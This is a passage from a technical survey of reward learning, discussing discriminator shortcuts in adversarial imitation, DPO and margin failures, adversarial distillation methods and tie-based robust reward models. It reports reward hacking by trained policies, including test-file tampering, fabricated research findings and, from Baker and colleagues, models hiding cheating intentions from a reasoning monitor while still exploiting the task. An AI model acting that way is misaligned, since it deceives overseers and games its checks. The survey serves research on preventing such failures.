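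In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms from camera images, using 100 human demonstrations per task. An improved version of GAIL learned to lift a red block, but performed poorly when two irrelevant blocks were nearby. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations, so it could recognise the expert regardless of what the arm did.

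Two tests support this explanation. In the first, Żołna and colleagues started the policy's training episodes from the same block positions as the demonstrations. This made the cue useless, and the policy did much better. In the second, they recorded 25 new demonstrations. The discriminator's output approached 1 for the old demonstrations but was below 0.5 for the new ones, so it misclassified them as the policy's behaviour.

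They then replaced the discriminator with an oracle that separated the two groups perfectly, giving 1 to every image from the expert and 0 to every image from the policy. On the simple lifting task, the oracle's policy earned about half as much true reward as the policy from TRAIL, a method they designed to ignore irrelevant cues. With the extra blocks present, the oracle's policy failed to learn at all.

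This failure differs from reward hacking because the policy can't control where the blocks start, so it has nothing to exploit. The reward no longer distinguishes better actions from worse ones. Reward hacking becomes possible when the reward depends on a cue that the policy can change to raise its score, such as the length of an answer.

Spectral normalisation, the best regulariser in Orsini and colleagues' comparison, improved GAIL slightly here but didn't solve the problem. The discriminator has to locate blocks to detect whether the arm has lifted the right one, and limiting how fast its output changes with its input doesn't identify which blocks matter.

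### Confident mistakes about rare responses

A reward function based on the right features can still be inaccurate where it has few labels. Under the plain Bradley-Terry loss, the gap between two responses' rewards stays finite only if labels disagree. If only one person compares a common response, A, with a rarely seen one, C, and picks C, there is no disagreement, so the gap in C's favour keeps growing until training stops. The response with the least evidence can therefore get the widest gap.

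That single label could easily be wrong. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) note in *Sail into the Headwind* that if A's true reward is 1 higher than C's, a person still picks C about 27% of the time. The paper studies methods such as DPO, whose reward is implicit in the policy's own probabilities, so a wide gap in C's favour directly makes C more likely.

Rashidinejad and Tian distinguish two kinds of damage:

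- *Type I reward hacking* happens when a poor, rarely seen response looks good by chance and the policy learns to produce it.
- *Type II reward hacking* happens when a good, rarely seen response looks bad by chance and a policy that already produced it stops doing so.

Type I and Type II reward hacking can both provably occur with only three possible responses and true rewards between 0 and 1. In the Type I example, most of the data cover the best response, yet with a probability of at least about 10%, the trained policy's reward falls short of the best policy's by more than 0.15. In the Type II example, the policy starts out optimal and loses more than 0.1 in reward with the same probability. The results cover DPO and several related methods, and staying close to the starting model doesn't reliably prevent either type.

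DPO has no margin, so a margin isn't necessary for these failures, but it could make them worse. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) analyses SimPO, a variant of DPO with a target margin, and derives that the loss keeps pushing hard after the preferred response becomes more likely than the dispreferred one, whether or not the preferred response is factually correct. Wang and colleagues suggest in their work on HelpSteer2 that the margin loss on correctly ranked pairs can be high enough to pull a model away from correct predictions, and that their scaled loss is probably more robust to annotation errors.

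The experimental evidence is mixed. In Li and colleagues' test with 20% label noise, both a constant margin and APLOT's adaptive margins gave more accurate reward models than the plain loss. But the test spread the wrong labels across a large dataset, where correct labels on similar pairs could outweigh them. That can't happen when a rare response has one wrong label and the dataset contains no similar pairs.

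The effect of having little preference data is clearer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports training reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences from a gold reward model, then using them for best-of-N selection. Hacking was worse with less data and with noisy labels, though it sometimes appeared without noise. These experiments didn't use an added margin.

One response is to limit confidence. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a term that stops predicted preferences from reaching 100%, and presents this as a guarantee against over-optimisation. The term should help with the lone label for C, but it wouldn't fix the quality-and-length example, where the gap is already limited and the weight still goes to length.

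Rashidinejad and Tian instead make training depend on how often each pair occurs. Their method, POWER, discounts responses that the data cover poorly. This solves their Type I example, but in the Type II example POWER still loses more than 0.2, because the rare response that it discounts is the good one. They therefore add *dynamic labels*, which drift during training towards the model's current prediction. A common pair changes the model before its label has drifted far, whereas a rare pair's label drifts first, so the pair's effect fades and the model stays close to where it started.

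The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and about 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rates were 18.5% for DPO, 25.4% for SimPO, 29.6% for POWER and 31.5% for POWER with dynamic labels. Dynamic labels also added 2.0 to 3.6 points in the three other settings. POWER differs from DPO in several ways, so its gain over DPO can't be attributed to its cautious treatment of rare responses alone.

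### A wider gap with a less likely preferred response

Another weakness of methods that train a policy directly on pairs is that their loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses. That difference can grow while both fall, as long as the dispreferred one falls faster. It can also grow while both rise, which is dangerous if the dispreferred response is unsafe.

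Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when this happens. Let *p* be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability, meaning the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises it fastest, and let *d* be the same for the dispreferred response. A small DPO step moves the parameters along p − d, so, up to a constant,

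change in preferred log-probability ≈ |p|² − p·d

change in dispreferred log-probability ≈ p·d − |d|²

The inner product p·d measures how much a step that makes one response more likely also makes the other more likely. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling *gradient entanglement*. Subtracting the second line from the first gives |p − d|², which is positive whenever p and d differ, so the gap widens. But the preferred response still becomes less likely if p·d exceeds |p|². The table gives an invented example of each possible outcome.

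| \|p\|² | \|d\|² | p·d | Preferred | Dispreferred | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −3.5 | +4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 | +2 |

The inner product of two responses' gradients tends to be large when the responses share many words. Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 to label the sentiment of short messages. When the two responses were single words, "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred one became more likely. When both continued with the same word, "sentiment", the preferred response became less likely, and a longer shared ending made its probability fall further. The gradients pointed in opposite directions at the word that differed and in nearly the same direction at the shared words.

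The exact condition didn't hold in the tests with shared endings, even though the preferred response became less likely. Yuan and colleagues think this is because their formula is accurate only for very small steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the explanation based on shared words than for the precise threshold.

With larger models and human-ranked summaries, DPO usually lowered the log-probabilities of both the preferred and dispreferred responses. Methods with an extra term that directly raises the preferred response's probability avoided this. The effect therefore comes from scoring only the difference between the two responses, and it occurs with or without a margin.

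A policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so if the preferred and dispreferred responses both become less likely, other responses become more likely. The drop in both is not reward hacking in itself, but the responses that gain probability may be ones nobody has judged. Scores from a separate reward model have no fixed total, so both can fall without favouring any other response.

### Experiments that change only the margin

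The most direct evidence about margins also comes from SimPO. Its implicit reward is the average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant, and its loss sets a target margin of γ between the rewards of the preferred and dispreferred responses. *SimPO* (2024) reports that as γ increased, the reward's accuracy at separating held-out pairs kept rising, but answer quality, measured by win rate on AlpacaEval 2, rose and then fell. The preferred responses also became less likely on average.

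The point at which pushing for separation causes reward hacking depends on the learning rate. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) used SimPO to train a small model, Pythia-1B, to summarise posts. At a learning rate that works well for DPO, every margin tested led to over-optimisation, and larger margins made it worse. At a lower learning rate, SimPO did much better, and a suitable margin helped.

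Limiting the gap may avoid part of the problem. *ξ-DPO* (2026) rescales SimPO's reward to keep the gap between −1 and 1. During training, the preferred response's reward rose steadily while the dispreferred response's reward fell, but this doesn't show whether the answers improved.

In all these experiments the reward and the policy are the same network, so a larger margin changes both. An experiment with reward models separate from the policy would train them on the same pairs with different margins, put their scores on one scale, and train the same policy on each. It would track both true quality and a cue such as length. Existing studies each cover part of this. Tests of margins in reward models mostly measure only benchmark accuracy, while Tien and colleagues and *Patterning in Practice* look for shortcuts without varying the margin.

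## Does renewing the comparison examples during training prevent hacking?

A frozen reward model can be badly wrong about behaviour absent from its training data, and optimisation tends to lead the policy to such behaviour. Adversarial training may remedy this because its discriminator keeps training on the policy's latest outputs. When the policy finds an exploit, the exploit soon appears among the negative examples, and its score should fall.

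Suppose 5% of a teacher model's answers end with an offer of further help, and 2% of its student's answers do. The best discriminator's score is a log density ratio, so the offer raises an answer's score by 0.95. If engineers freeze the discriminator, that bonus never changes, and the student learns to add the offer to every answer. If the discriminator keeps training, the bonus shrinks as the student makes the offer more often. It reaches zero at 5% and becomes a penalty beyond that, lowering the score by 2.94 when half the student's answers include the offer.

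Renewing the comparison examples can prevent hacking only if the exploit is rarer in the reference answers than in the policy's answers and the discriminator can recognise it.

### Frozen and updated discriminators

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test. It introduced generative adversarial distillation (GAD), the method in which Cui and colleagues later found a partial collapse among the student's scores. The discriminator that scores the student's answers starts as a copy of the student with an added scoring layer. After every batch, it is retrained to rank the teacher's answers above the student's latest ones.

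In a warm-up pass through the data, the student first learns to copy the teacher's answers while the discriminator learns to tell the two models apart.

To test this, Chi and colleagues warmed up a student by fine-tuning, trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes, and then used that discriminator as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the student was hacking the reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average length. When they kept updating the discriminator, they saw no sign of hacking through what they describe as thousands of steps. Their standard run has about 2,400 steps, a third of which are warm-up.

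This is good evidence that updating the discriminator prevented runaway length, but weaker evidence about other kinds of hacking, because length was the only symptom Chi and colleagues reported. GAD's students also became somewhat wordier, with the 14-billion-parameter student's average answer on the held-out chat prompts growing from 322 to 439 tokens. For the main results, Chi and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with acceptable answer lengths, so those results would not show a late increase in length.

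GAD did improve answer quality. GPT-4o scored the 7-billion-parameter student's answers at 48.7 before distillation, 49.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers and 50.8 after GAD. The teacher scored 51.7. In almost all the human evaluations, annotators preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the alternative's less than 30% of the time.

Both the student and the discriminator needed a warm-up. Without the student's, the score fell from 50.8 to 49.7. Chi and colleagues attribute this to a discriminator that could separate the two models too easily, the same saturation problem seen in GAIL. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the score was 49.0, slightly worse than fine-tuning alone, because the discriminator was too weak to give useful feedback. A larger discriminator didn't help. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 48.9 with a discriminator of its own size and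 47.8 with one of 7 billion parameters.

### When the reward keeps moving

Updating the discriminator changes the reward while the policy is learning from it, which makes learning harder. The discriminator can also forget to give low scores to bad behaviour it no longer sees. If the policy shifts from inventing answers to refusing to answer, invented answers disappear from the negatives. Nothing in the training data then keeps their scores low, so the policy may start inventing answers again.

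In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) keep training the discriminator on older answers. They store the 4,096 most recent comparisons between teacher and student answers and draw half of each discriminator batch from this pool. GRPO still trains the student only on fresh answers, so the older ones affect the student only through the reward.

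Their example has the same proportions as the turning example. The teacher gives answer A rather than B 80% of the time and the current student 20%, so fresh negatives alone again produce a gap of 2.77. Now suppose that recent versions of the student gave each answer half the time. If half the negatives come from the pool, 35% of all negatives are A and 65% are B, so the gap becomes

log(0.80 / 0.35) − log(0.20 / 0.65) = 2.01

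The reward therefore changes less when the student's behaviour swings temporarily. With only two kinds of answer, this wouldn't change the student's training, because GRPO's advantages would be the same for either gap between their rewards. With three or more, the pool affects training if it changes the order or relative spacing of the rewards.

Old negatives also bias the reward. If the student reaches the teacher's 80–20 split while the pool is still evenly divided, fresh negatives alone would give a reward gap of zero. Mixing them with the pool gives a gap of 0.77, which keeps pushing the student towards A until the pool catches up. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the reward more accurate overall if it reduces random error by more than the square of this bias. They assume this condition holds and do not measure whether it does.

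Persistent negatives were compared with GAD on two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using three training runs for each. Three language models judged the answers on four sets of prompts. Averaged over the four sets, persistent negatives raised scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and the judge. All 24 comparisons favoured persistent negatives, although the comparisons are not independent because they share prompts and reference answers.

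Training also looked steadier with persistent negatives. Before each update, Ma and colleagues measured how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the student's latest one. Over 748 updates, this accuracy fell below 50% six times with GAD and once with persistent negatives. One would expect such a dip just after the student finds an exploit. But the counts come from a single run of each method, and dips were rare in both. Average accuracy was about 90% throughout, so the students remained easy to tell from the teacher.

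The pool covers only the last 16 steps, so it contains no examples of an exploit that the student stopped using a hundred steps earlier. The gains may therefore come more from a smoother reward than from keeping older examples. Ma and colleagues measured answer quality and stability but did not test for hacking directly.

### Can a judge learn what makes an answer correct?

A discriminator might only ever learn superficial differences, such as length and wording. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, argue that renewing the comparison examples can prevent this. Once the policy has copied the references' superficial features, those features no longer distinguish its outputs from the references, so the discriminator has to find deeper ones.

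Reinforced adversarial learning (RAL) uses a language model as the judge. The judge receives a question and a final answer, but not the policy's reasoning, and estimates the probability that the answer came from the reference set. For correctly formatted answers, that probability is the whole reward. To stop the judge from improving much faster than the policy, RAL skips the judge's updates when its recent accuracy exceeds a threshold (90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks). After a set number of skipped updates, RAL updates the judge anyway.

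Bou and colleagues first tested RAL on three tasks with exact checkers, which they used only to measure the results. The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers, writing a short program that combines given numbers to reach a target (Countdown-Code), and working out a molecule's chemical formula from a text description of its structure. The table shows accuracy for all but Countdown-Code, where it shows the checker's score, which includes partial credit of 0.2 for a readable program that fails.

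| Training method | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the references | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Reward from the exact checker | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| RAL, judge the same size as the policy | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, largest judge | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |

With the largest judges, RAL matched the exact checker on the first two tasks, within the margin of error, and beat it on the third. When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO learns nothing from a checker, but the judge can score a nearly correct answer above a wild guess. Bou and colleagues suggest this explains the chemistry result, and they found that RAL produced useful differences in reward in many more groups.

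Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than the checker-based runs, which gives it an advantage in the comparison. They report each method's best accuracy during training, so the table would not show a later decline. In chemistry, ordinary fine-tuning beat every form of reinforcement learning by a wide margin.

Larger judges helped here, whereas a larger discriminator had not helped GAD. This may be because telling a correct product from a nearly correct one requires arithmetic that a small judge cannot do. These tasks also suit the method unusually well because a multiplication has one right answer and leaves almost no room for style. Once the policy writes numbers of plausible length, correctness is nearly the only difference left to detect.

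Countdown-Code also let the policy cheat by rewriting the test, because the policy returned both its program and the file that tests the program. Bou and colleagues saw little of this tampering. They contrast their result with an earlier study by Damani and colleagues, which found tampering after deliberately training a model on examples of cheating.

However, the prompt for RAL's judge stated whether each answer had changed the test file, and none of the reference answers had. Any tampering therefore showed that an answer came from the policy. The experiment supports the claim that a renewed judge suppresses an exploit when its input reveals that exploit, but provides no evidence about tampering that the judge would have to detect without being told.

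### Comparing answers side by side

RARO, an earlier method from *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), came close to matching an exact checker. Its critic reads an expert's answer and the policy's answer together, reasons about them, and then picks the expert's or declares a tie. The same language model serves as both policy and critic.

Without the tie option, the critic would end up guessing once the policy became nearly as good as the expert, and the policy's reward would be mostly noise. In the mathematics experiments, the critic received 1 for a correct choice, 0 for a wrong one and about 0.55 for a tie, so declaring a tie gave it a higher expected reward whenever its chance of choosing correctly was below about 55%. The policy also received a partial reward for a tie.

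On a simple number puzzle, RARO reached 54.4% accuracy, compared with 57.7% for training with a checker and 40.7% for fine-tuning on the experts' answers. On DeepMath, a set of harder mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.5% with RARO and 66.2% with a checker. The best alternative without a checker reached 49.3%.

RARO keeps all past answers and mixes them into the critic's training. Without these past answers, a smaller model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with fine-tuning alone. This was the largest drop from removing any of five components, though several others were almost as large. The result is stronger evidence for keeping old negatives than the results from Ma and colleagues, because an exact checker measured accuracy and RARO kept answers from the whole run.

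### Writing that no program can check

Most writing has no exact checker, so Bou and colleagues asked a model to write a plausible research abstract without telling it that all the reference abstracts were biomedical. They compared RAL with a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which saw each generated abstract beside a real one and had to pick the real one. They told the judge that the real abstracts were biomedical.

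The policy's reward from the frozen judge rose steadily, but the abstracts did not become biomedical. By the end, 125 of 128 were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. Under RAL, almost all the abstracts became biomedical, and their variety fell, then returned to roughly its starting level.

The contrast may not be due to updating alone, because the frozen judge was also another company's model with no training on this task, compared abstracts in pairs, and gave rewards of only 0 or 1. GAD's frozen discriminator is a fairer comparison because it had trained on the student's own answers.

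The hardest task was writing the abstract of a grant application to the US National Institutes of Health from its title alone. The policy had 32 billion parameters and the judge 235 billion. To keep the judge from forgetting, a third of its training examples came from the last 500 batches of the policy's output and the matching references. An averaged copy of the judge gave the rewards, so that they changed gradually.

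The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on old ones stayed high. Bou and colleagues say this fits a cycle in which a new feature of the abstracts briefly misleads the judge, then stops misleading it even while the policy continues to use it. We would expect this behaviour if the argument for renewal is right.

People with or studying for biomedical doctorates then compared the generated abstracts with real ones. They mistook the real abstract for the generated one 55% of the time, so they did no better than guessing. The rate was 44% for abstracts generated before RAL and between 21% and 37% for those written by three leading commercial models. When five language models judged instead, they made this mistake 35% of the time with RAL's abstracts and at most 4% of the time with any others.

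However, an abstract can look real without being a good grant abstract. The policy was given only a title, so it had no research to report, but its later abstracts described preliminary findings. One claimed that a new treatment had worked in mice. Real applications do report such findings, so updating the judge gives it no basis for marking them down, and it may even reward them. If the true reward includes honesty, fabricating such findings is reward hacking, and renewal encourages it. Bou and colleagues propose giving real results to both the policy and the judge as a next step.

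### Adding a discriminator to another reward

A discriminator can also restrain a separate task reward. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a model to play chords along with a live melody. The task reward came from learned models of how well chords fit a melody, plus penalties for breaking certain rules. Policies trained on this reward alone learned to repeat a few safe chords.

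Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that compares the policy's chord sequences with those of real songs and ignores the melody. A repetitive accompaniment that fits the melody gets a low reward from the discriminator because it doesn't resemble a real song, while a realistic sequence that clashes with the melody gets a low task reward.

The policy receives GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output. After a warm-up, the discriminator trains only when this reward has averaged more than 1 (a D of about 0.63) over the last three policy updates, which means the policy has learned to score well against it. In a run of 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator trained only 67 times.

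The next table gives the results on held-out melodies. *Harmony* is the share of time the melody's note belongs to the current chord, and *diversity* estimates how many distinct chord patterns the model plays.

| | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Task reward only | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Task reward and discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Discriminator's weight doubled | 0.456 | 26.3 |
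| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony, and the diversity gain was consistent across three training runs. Both conditions also included a KL penalty, so that penalty had not prevented the repetition. Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony below the level reached without a discriminator.

Twelve experienced musicians also played with the new model and with ReaLchords, an earlier system without a discriminator. They rated the new model higher for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. One complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". The two systems also differed in their training data and in a term that encourages variety, so the discriminator may not explain all of the difference in ratings.

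Renewal did not prevent hacking in one experiment by Wu and colleagues. When they removed the rule penalties but kept the discriminator, the policy hacked the remaining rewards with invalid chord sequences, which never occur in the real data and should be easy for a discriminator to recognise. This may be because the discriminator's reward, −log(1 − D), cannot fall below zero, so an invalid sequence can lose that bonus but still keep a high score from the task reward. Restoring only the penalty for invalid sequences fixed the problem.

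### Errors that both models share

Retraining cannot correct a mistake that the discriminator cannot detect. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter student produces a plausible but wrong date. A discriminator built from the same model probably doesn't contain the right date either, so it cannot distinguish the wrong date from the teacher's. More updates would not help, because wrong dates have no common feature to learn.

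In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other without any outside reference can end up with the same blind spots. They cite experiments with URPO, which trains one model as both policy and evaluator. Without human preference data, the model's own rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator.

The methods in this section use answers written by a teacher or an expert as an outside reference, which limits how far the two models can drift together. RARO also uses a single model in both roles, and using separate models lowered its accuracy slightly. But that test was in mathematics, where the critic can compare an answer with the expert's. A fixed set of references is much less useful for judging an open-ended answer that differs from all of them.

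A policy may also adapt by hiding an exploit instead of giving it up. Wang and colleagues describe work by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to check a coding model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, models learned to keep their intentions out of the reasoning and kept exploiting the task.

New human judgements are another source of outside information. In iterated RLHF, people label the policy's latest responses, engineers retrain the reward model on those labels, and the policy trains again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this process in AlpacaFarm, a controlled benchmark, and found that over-optimisation tended to decrease with each round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, although performance improved less in later rounds.

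Policies carried over from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, even after the reward improved. Restarting each round from the original policy was more reliable but limited how far optimisation could go. This suggests that in adversarial methods, which never restart the policy, an exploit may do lasting damage even if the discriminator later learns to reject it.

### How good can an imitator become?

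A discriminator rewards resemblance to the references, not quality. If an answer is better than anything the teacher would write, the discriminator can recognise it as easily as a worse one, and its density ratio is just as low. For the same reason, the discriminator doesn't correct faults in the references. In the opening example, it penalises offers of further help only when the model makes them more often than the teacher's rate of 5%, even if readers would prefer none.

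This limit does no harm when the references are perfect, as in multiplication. It matters more in conversation, where the teacher is another fallible model. With GPT-4o as judge, GAD's largest student scored 52.1 and its teacher 51.7, but this small difference is weak evidence that the student surpassed the teacher. Adding a task reward, as Wu and colleagues did, gives the policy a goal beyond imitation, but it also brings back a reward that the policy can hack.

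Most of the tests are also short, and longer training gives a policy more time to find an exploit that the discriminator misses. The adversarial phase lasted 748 updates for Ma and colleagues, 1,000 for the music model and about 1,600 for GAD. Bou and colleagues trained for several thousand steps on the tasks with checkers.

Language models judged most of the open-ended results, and they may share the discriminator's weaknesses. If a student's style improved while its facts got worse, a judge that couldn't detect the errors could still give it a higher score. Exact checkers would detect them, and RAL's largest judges did well when measured by such checkers. But tasks with exact checkers also give a policy the fewest ways to produce wrong answers that look right.

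## How can a reward be taught which differences to ignore?

Some training methods do the opposite of a separation penalty and mark differences that should not affect the score.

The simplest way to teach a reward to ignore a difference is to train it on a tied pair. In the earlier example, preferred answers were 1 unit better and 2 units longer. Suppose people also compare two answers of equal quality, one of them 2 units longer, and call it a tie. The difference between their rewards is twice the weight on length, so a reward that scores them equally must give length no weight.

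In practice a tie enters training as one more loss, not as a strict requirement:

tie loss = ½ log(1 + exp(−gap)) + ½ log(1 + exp(gap))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over both possible labels, so it is lowest when the gap is zero. The table shows the weights that minimise the total loss, with their squares again summing to 1. As before, padding makes an answer 3 units longer and 1 unit worse.

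| Ties per labelled pair | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Score change from padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 | +2.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | +1.80 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.05 | −0.85 |

It takes at least one tie per labelled pair to stop the reward from favouring padding. With fewer, the labelled pairs outweigh the ties. The tied answers must also be equally good. If the longer answer were more accurate, the tie would train the reward to ignore accuracy.

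### Ties from unrelated questions

Preference datasets contain few ties, and their makers often throw them out. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, manufacture them by shuffling the data. Each prompt receives the answers to two other prompts, and three rules supply the labels:

- If both answers belong to the prompt, the human label stands.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins.
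- If neither belongs to the prompt, they tie.

A long cake recipe and a short note on tyre pressure are equally useless replies to a question about tax, so they tie despite their different lengths. The second rule also helps when preferred answers tend to have bold headings, because off-topic answers with bold headings now appear on the losing side too. Each original pair yields eight new wins and six ties. Liu and colleagues kept only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model predicted badly, and the dataset still grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

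Liu and colleagues then used the reward models to train policies with DPO. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote five answers per prompt, and each reward model picked the best and worst as training data. Replacing the ordinary reward model with RRM raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.5% to 52.5% and made answers 29% shorter. The uncorrected win rate rose much less, from 41.1% to 43.3%. In another test, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. Best-of-N selection then favoured answers with that phrase more when it used the ordinary reward model than when it used RRM.

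However, nearly all the improvement came from the pairs in which an on-topic answer beats an off-topic one. Without the ties, the length-corrected win rate was 51.7%, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, rose slightly from 8.31 to 8.44.

One possible reason is that a neural network, unlike the linear reward in the example, can make the effect of length depend on relevance. It can give all off-topic answers the same low score and reward length only among on-topic answers. Such a reward fits every tie but still favours padding. The proof in *RRM* that the added pairs remove the influence of features like length does not cover this case.

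The second rule also has a weakness, because it assumes that even the dispreferred answer suits its own prompt. If the prompt is a dangerous request, the dispreferred answer may contain the dangerous instructions, and the rule trains the reward to prefer them to a harmless answer to a different prompt. This did no visible harm to safety accuracy on RewardBench, which rose from 78.5% to 83.9%, but reasoning accuracy fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suspect that style is less misleading in mathematics and code.

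### Listing what should matter instead

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that lists the relevant features of a text because nobody can list every irrelevant one. Crome uses a language model to identify which qualities matter for a given question, such as accuracy or clarity. The model then rewrites answers to improve or damage one quality at a time, and Crome labels the better version as preferred.

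A rewrite for clarity may also make the answer longer, so the reward could again favour length instead of quality. To counter this, Crome puts the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. It does the same with the original pairs.

Srivastava and colleagues show that, in an idealised model, the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. Their theorem assumes perfect rewrites and irrelevant features that don't change when a relevant one does. The clarity example breaks the second assumption, so the theorem is only a rough guide.

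On RewardBench, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma reward model that compares two answers directly scored 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome. Crome's advantage over RRM was largest on safety. On the harder chat questions, RRM did better than Crome in three of six comparisons across models and training losses.

Srivastava and colleagues also compared several kinds of tie, and every kind improved on the rewrites alone. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench score. A different kind did best on reWordBench, which alters prompts and answers without changing their meaning. To make these ties, the language model rewrites the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping the loser's style, and the rewritten answer is tied with the winner under their own question. Because the tie is on topic, the reward can't use the loophole described above. But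 if the rewrite leaves an error in, the tie trains the reward to overlook that error.

Crome also needs a list of the qualities that matter. Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied both the list and the rewrites. When Srivastava and colleagues used the open model Gemma-3-27B instead, Crome scored 85.2% on RewardBench, still above RRM. They didn't test what happens when the list omits something important. If it omitted honesty, say, no rewrite would target it, and only the original preference pairs could train the reward to favour honest responses.

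They trained no policy, so the evidence on hacking comes from best-of-N selection. When each reward model chose from 32 answers, GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better 44.8% of the time and the ordinary reward model's choice better 21.9% of the time, with ties for the rest. Crome's lead grew steadily from N = 4 to N = 32, which is encouraging because a larger N is a harder test.

### Similar behaviour, similar reward

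A tie applies to one chosen pair. A similarity penalty extends the idea to all pairs, in proportion to how alike they are:

penalty ∝ sum over pairs of similarity × (difference in reward)²

For small gaps, the tie loss is approximately 0.69 + gap²/8, so a tie has almost the same effect as this penalty has on a very similar pair.

*Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Audiffren, Valko and colleagues, 2026) adds the penalty to maximum entropy IRL so that the learner can use trajectories of unknown quality, such as recordings of ordinary drivers, alongside a few from an expert. The work is older than its 2026 date, since its newest reference is from 2013.

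In one test by Audiffren and colleagues, the expert walked round a pit anticlockwise. Going clockwise would have been just as good, but the single demonstration didn't show that. They measured the similarity of routes by the number of turns in each. Both routes have one turn, so the penalty made their rewards more similar, and the learner crossed the pit less often than with plain maximum entropy IRL. The measure worked because they already knew that good routes turn exactly once.

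The motorway test used a general-purpose measure, based on how often each drive involved collisions, leaving the road or using particular lanes. With one expert drive and 20 unlabelled ones, the penalty helped when at least 15% of the unlabelled drives followed the expert's way of driving. When none did, the learner did worse than without the penalty, and adding more unlabelled drives worsened its performance further.

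A poor measure of similarity can also teach the reward to ignore the most important differences. Two drives that differ only in one collision would be similar under many measures, so the penalty would shrink the reward difference between crashing and not crashing. A heavy enough penalty pushes the whole reward towards a constant.

### Treating the policy's behaviour as unlabelled

Adversarial imitation creates a version of the same problem by labelling even the policy's successes as bad, which pushes the discriminator towards irrelevant cues. Xu and Denil (2019) compare this failure, which makes rewards too low, with reward hacking, where rewards are too high. They argue in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* that in both cases the policy's behaviour is an unlabelled mixture of good and bad.

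Suppose a share η of it is good. Let D be the discriminator's estimate that a piece of behaviour is good, so that the loss is −log D if the behaviour really is good (the "good-loss") and −log(1 − D) if it is bad (the "bad-loss"). The ideal training loss is

η × good-loss on successes + (1 − η) × bad-loss on failures

Nobody has labelled the failures. But the policy's behaviour consists of successes and failures in known shares, so its average bad-loss is

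bad-loss on policy = η × bad-loss on successes + (1 − η) × bad-loss on failures

If the expert's demonstrations represent the successes, rearranging gives the missing term:

(1 − η) × bad-loss on failures = bad-loss on policy − η × bad-loss on expert

The loss then needs only the expert's and the policy's data:

η × good-loss on expert + bad-loss on policy − η × bad-loss on expert

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best discriminator, D = η × ρ_expert / ρ_policy, as long as this does not exceed 1. Suppose half the policy's attempts succeed, and those successes look the same as the expert's. The density ratio for successful behaviour is then 2, so with η = 0.5 the discriminator outputs 1 for every success, whether it came from the expert or the policy, and 0 for every failure. GAIL's best discriminator would output only 0.67 for the same successes.

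A large network can memorise the demonstrations and make the bad-loss on the expert arbitrarily large, which drives the total loss towards minus infinity. The last two terms together represent the loss on failures, which can't be negative, so Xu and Denil use a method from Kiryo and colleagues to stop their sum from falling below a small negative number. Separating all the policy's behaviour from the expert's then no longer lowers the loss.

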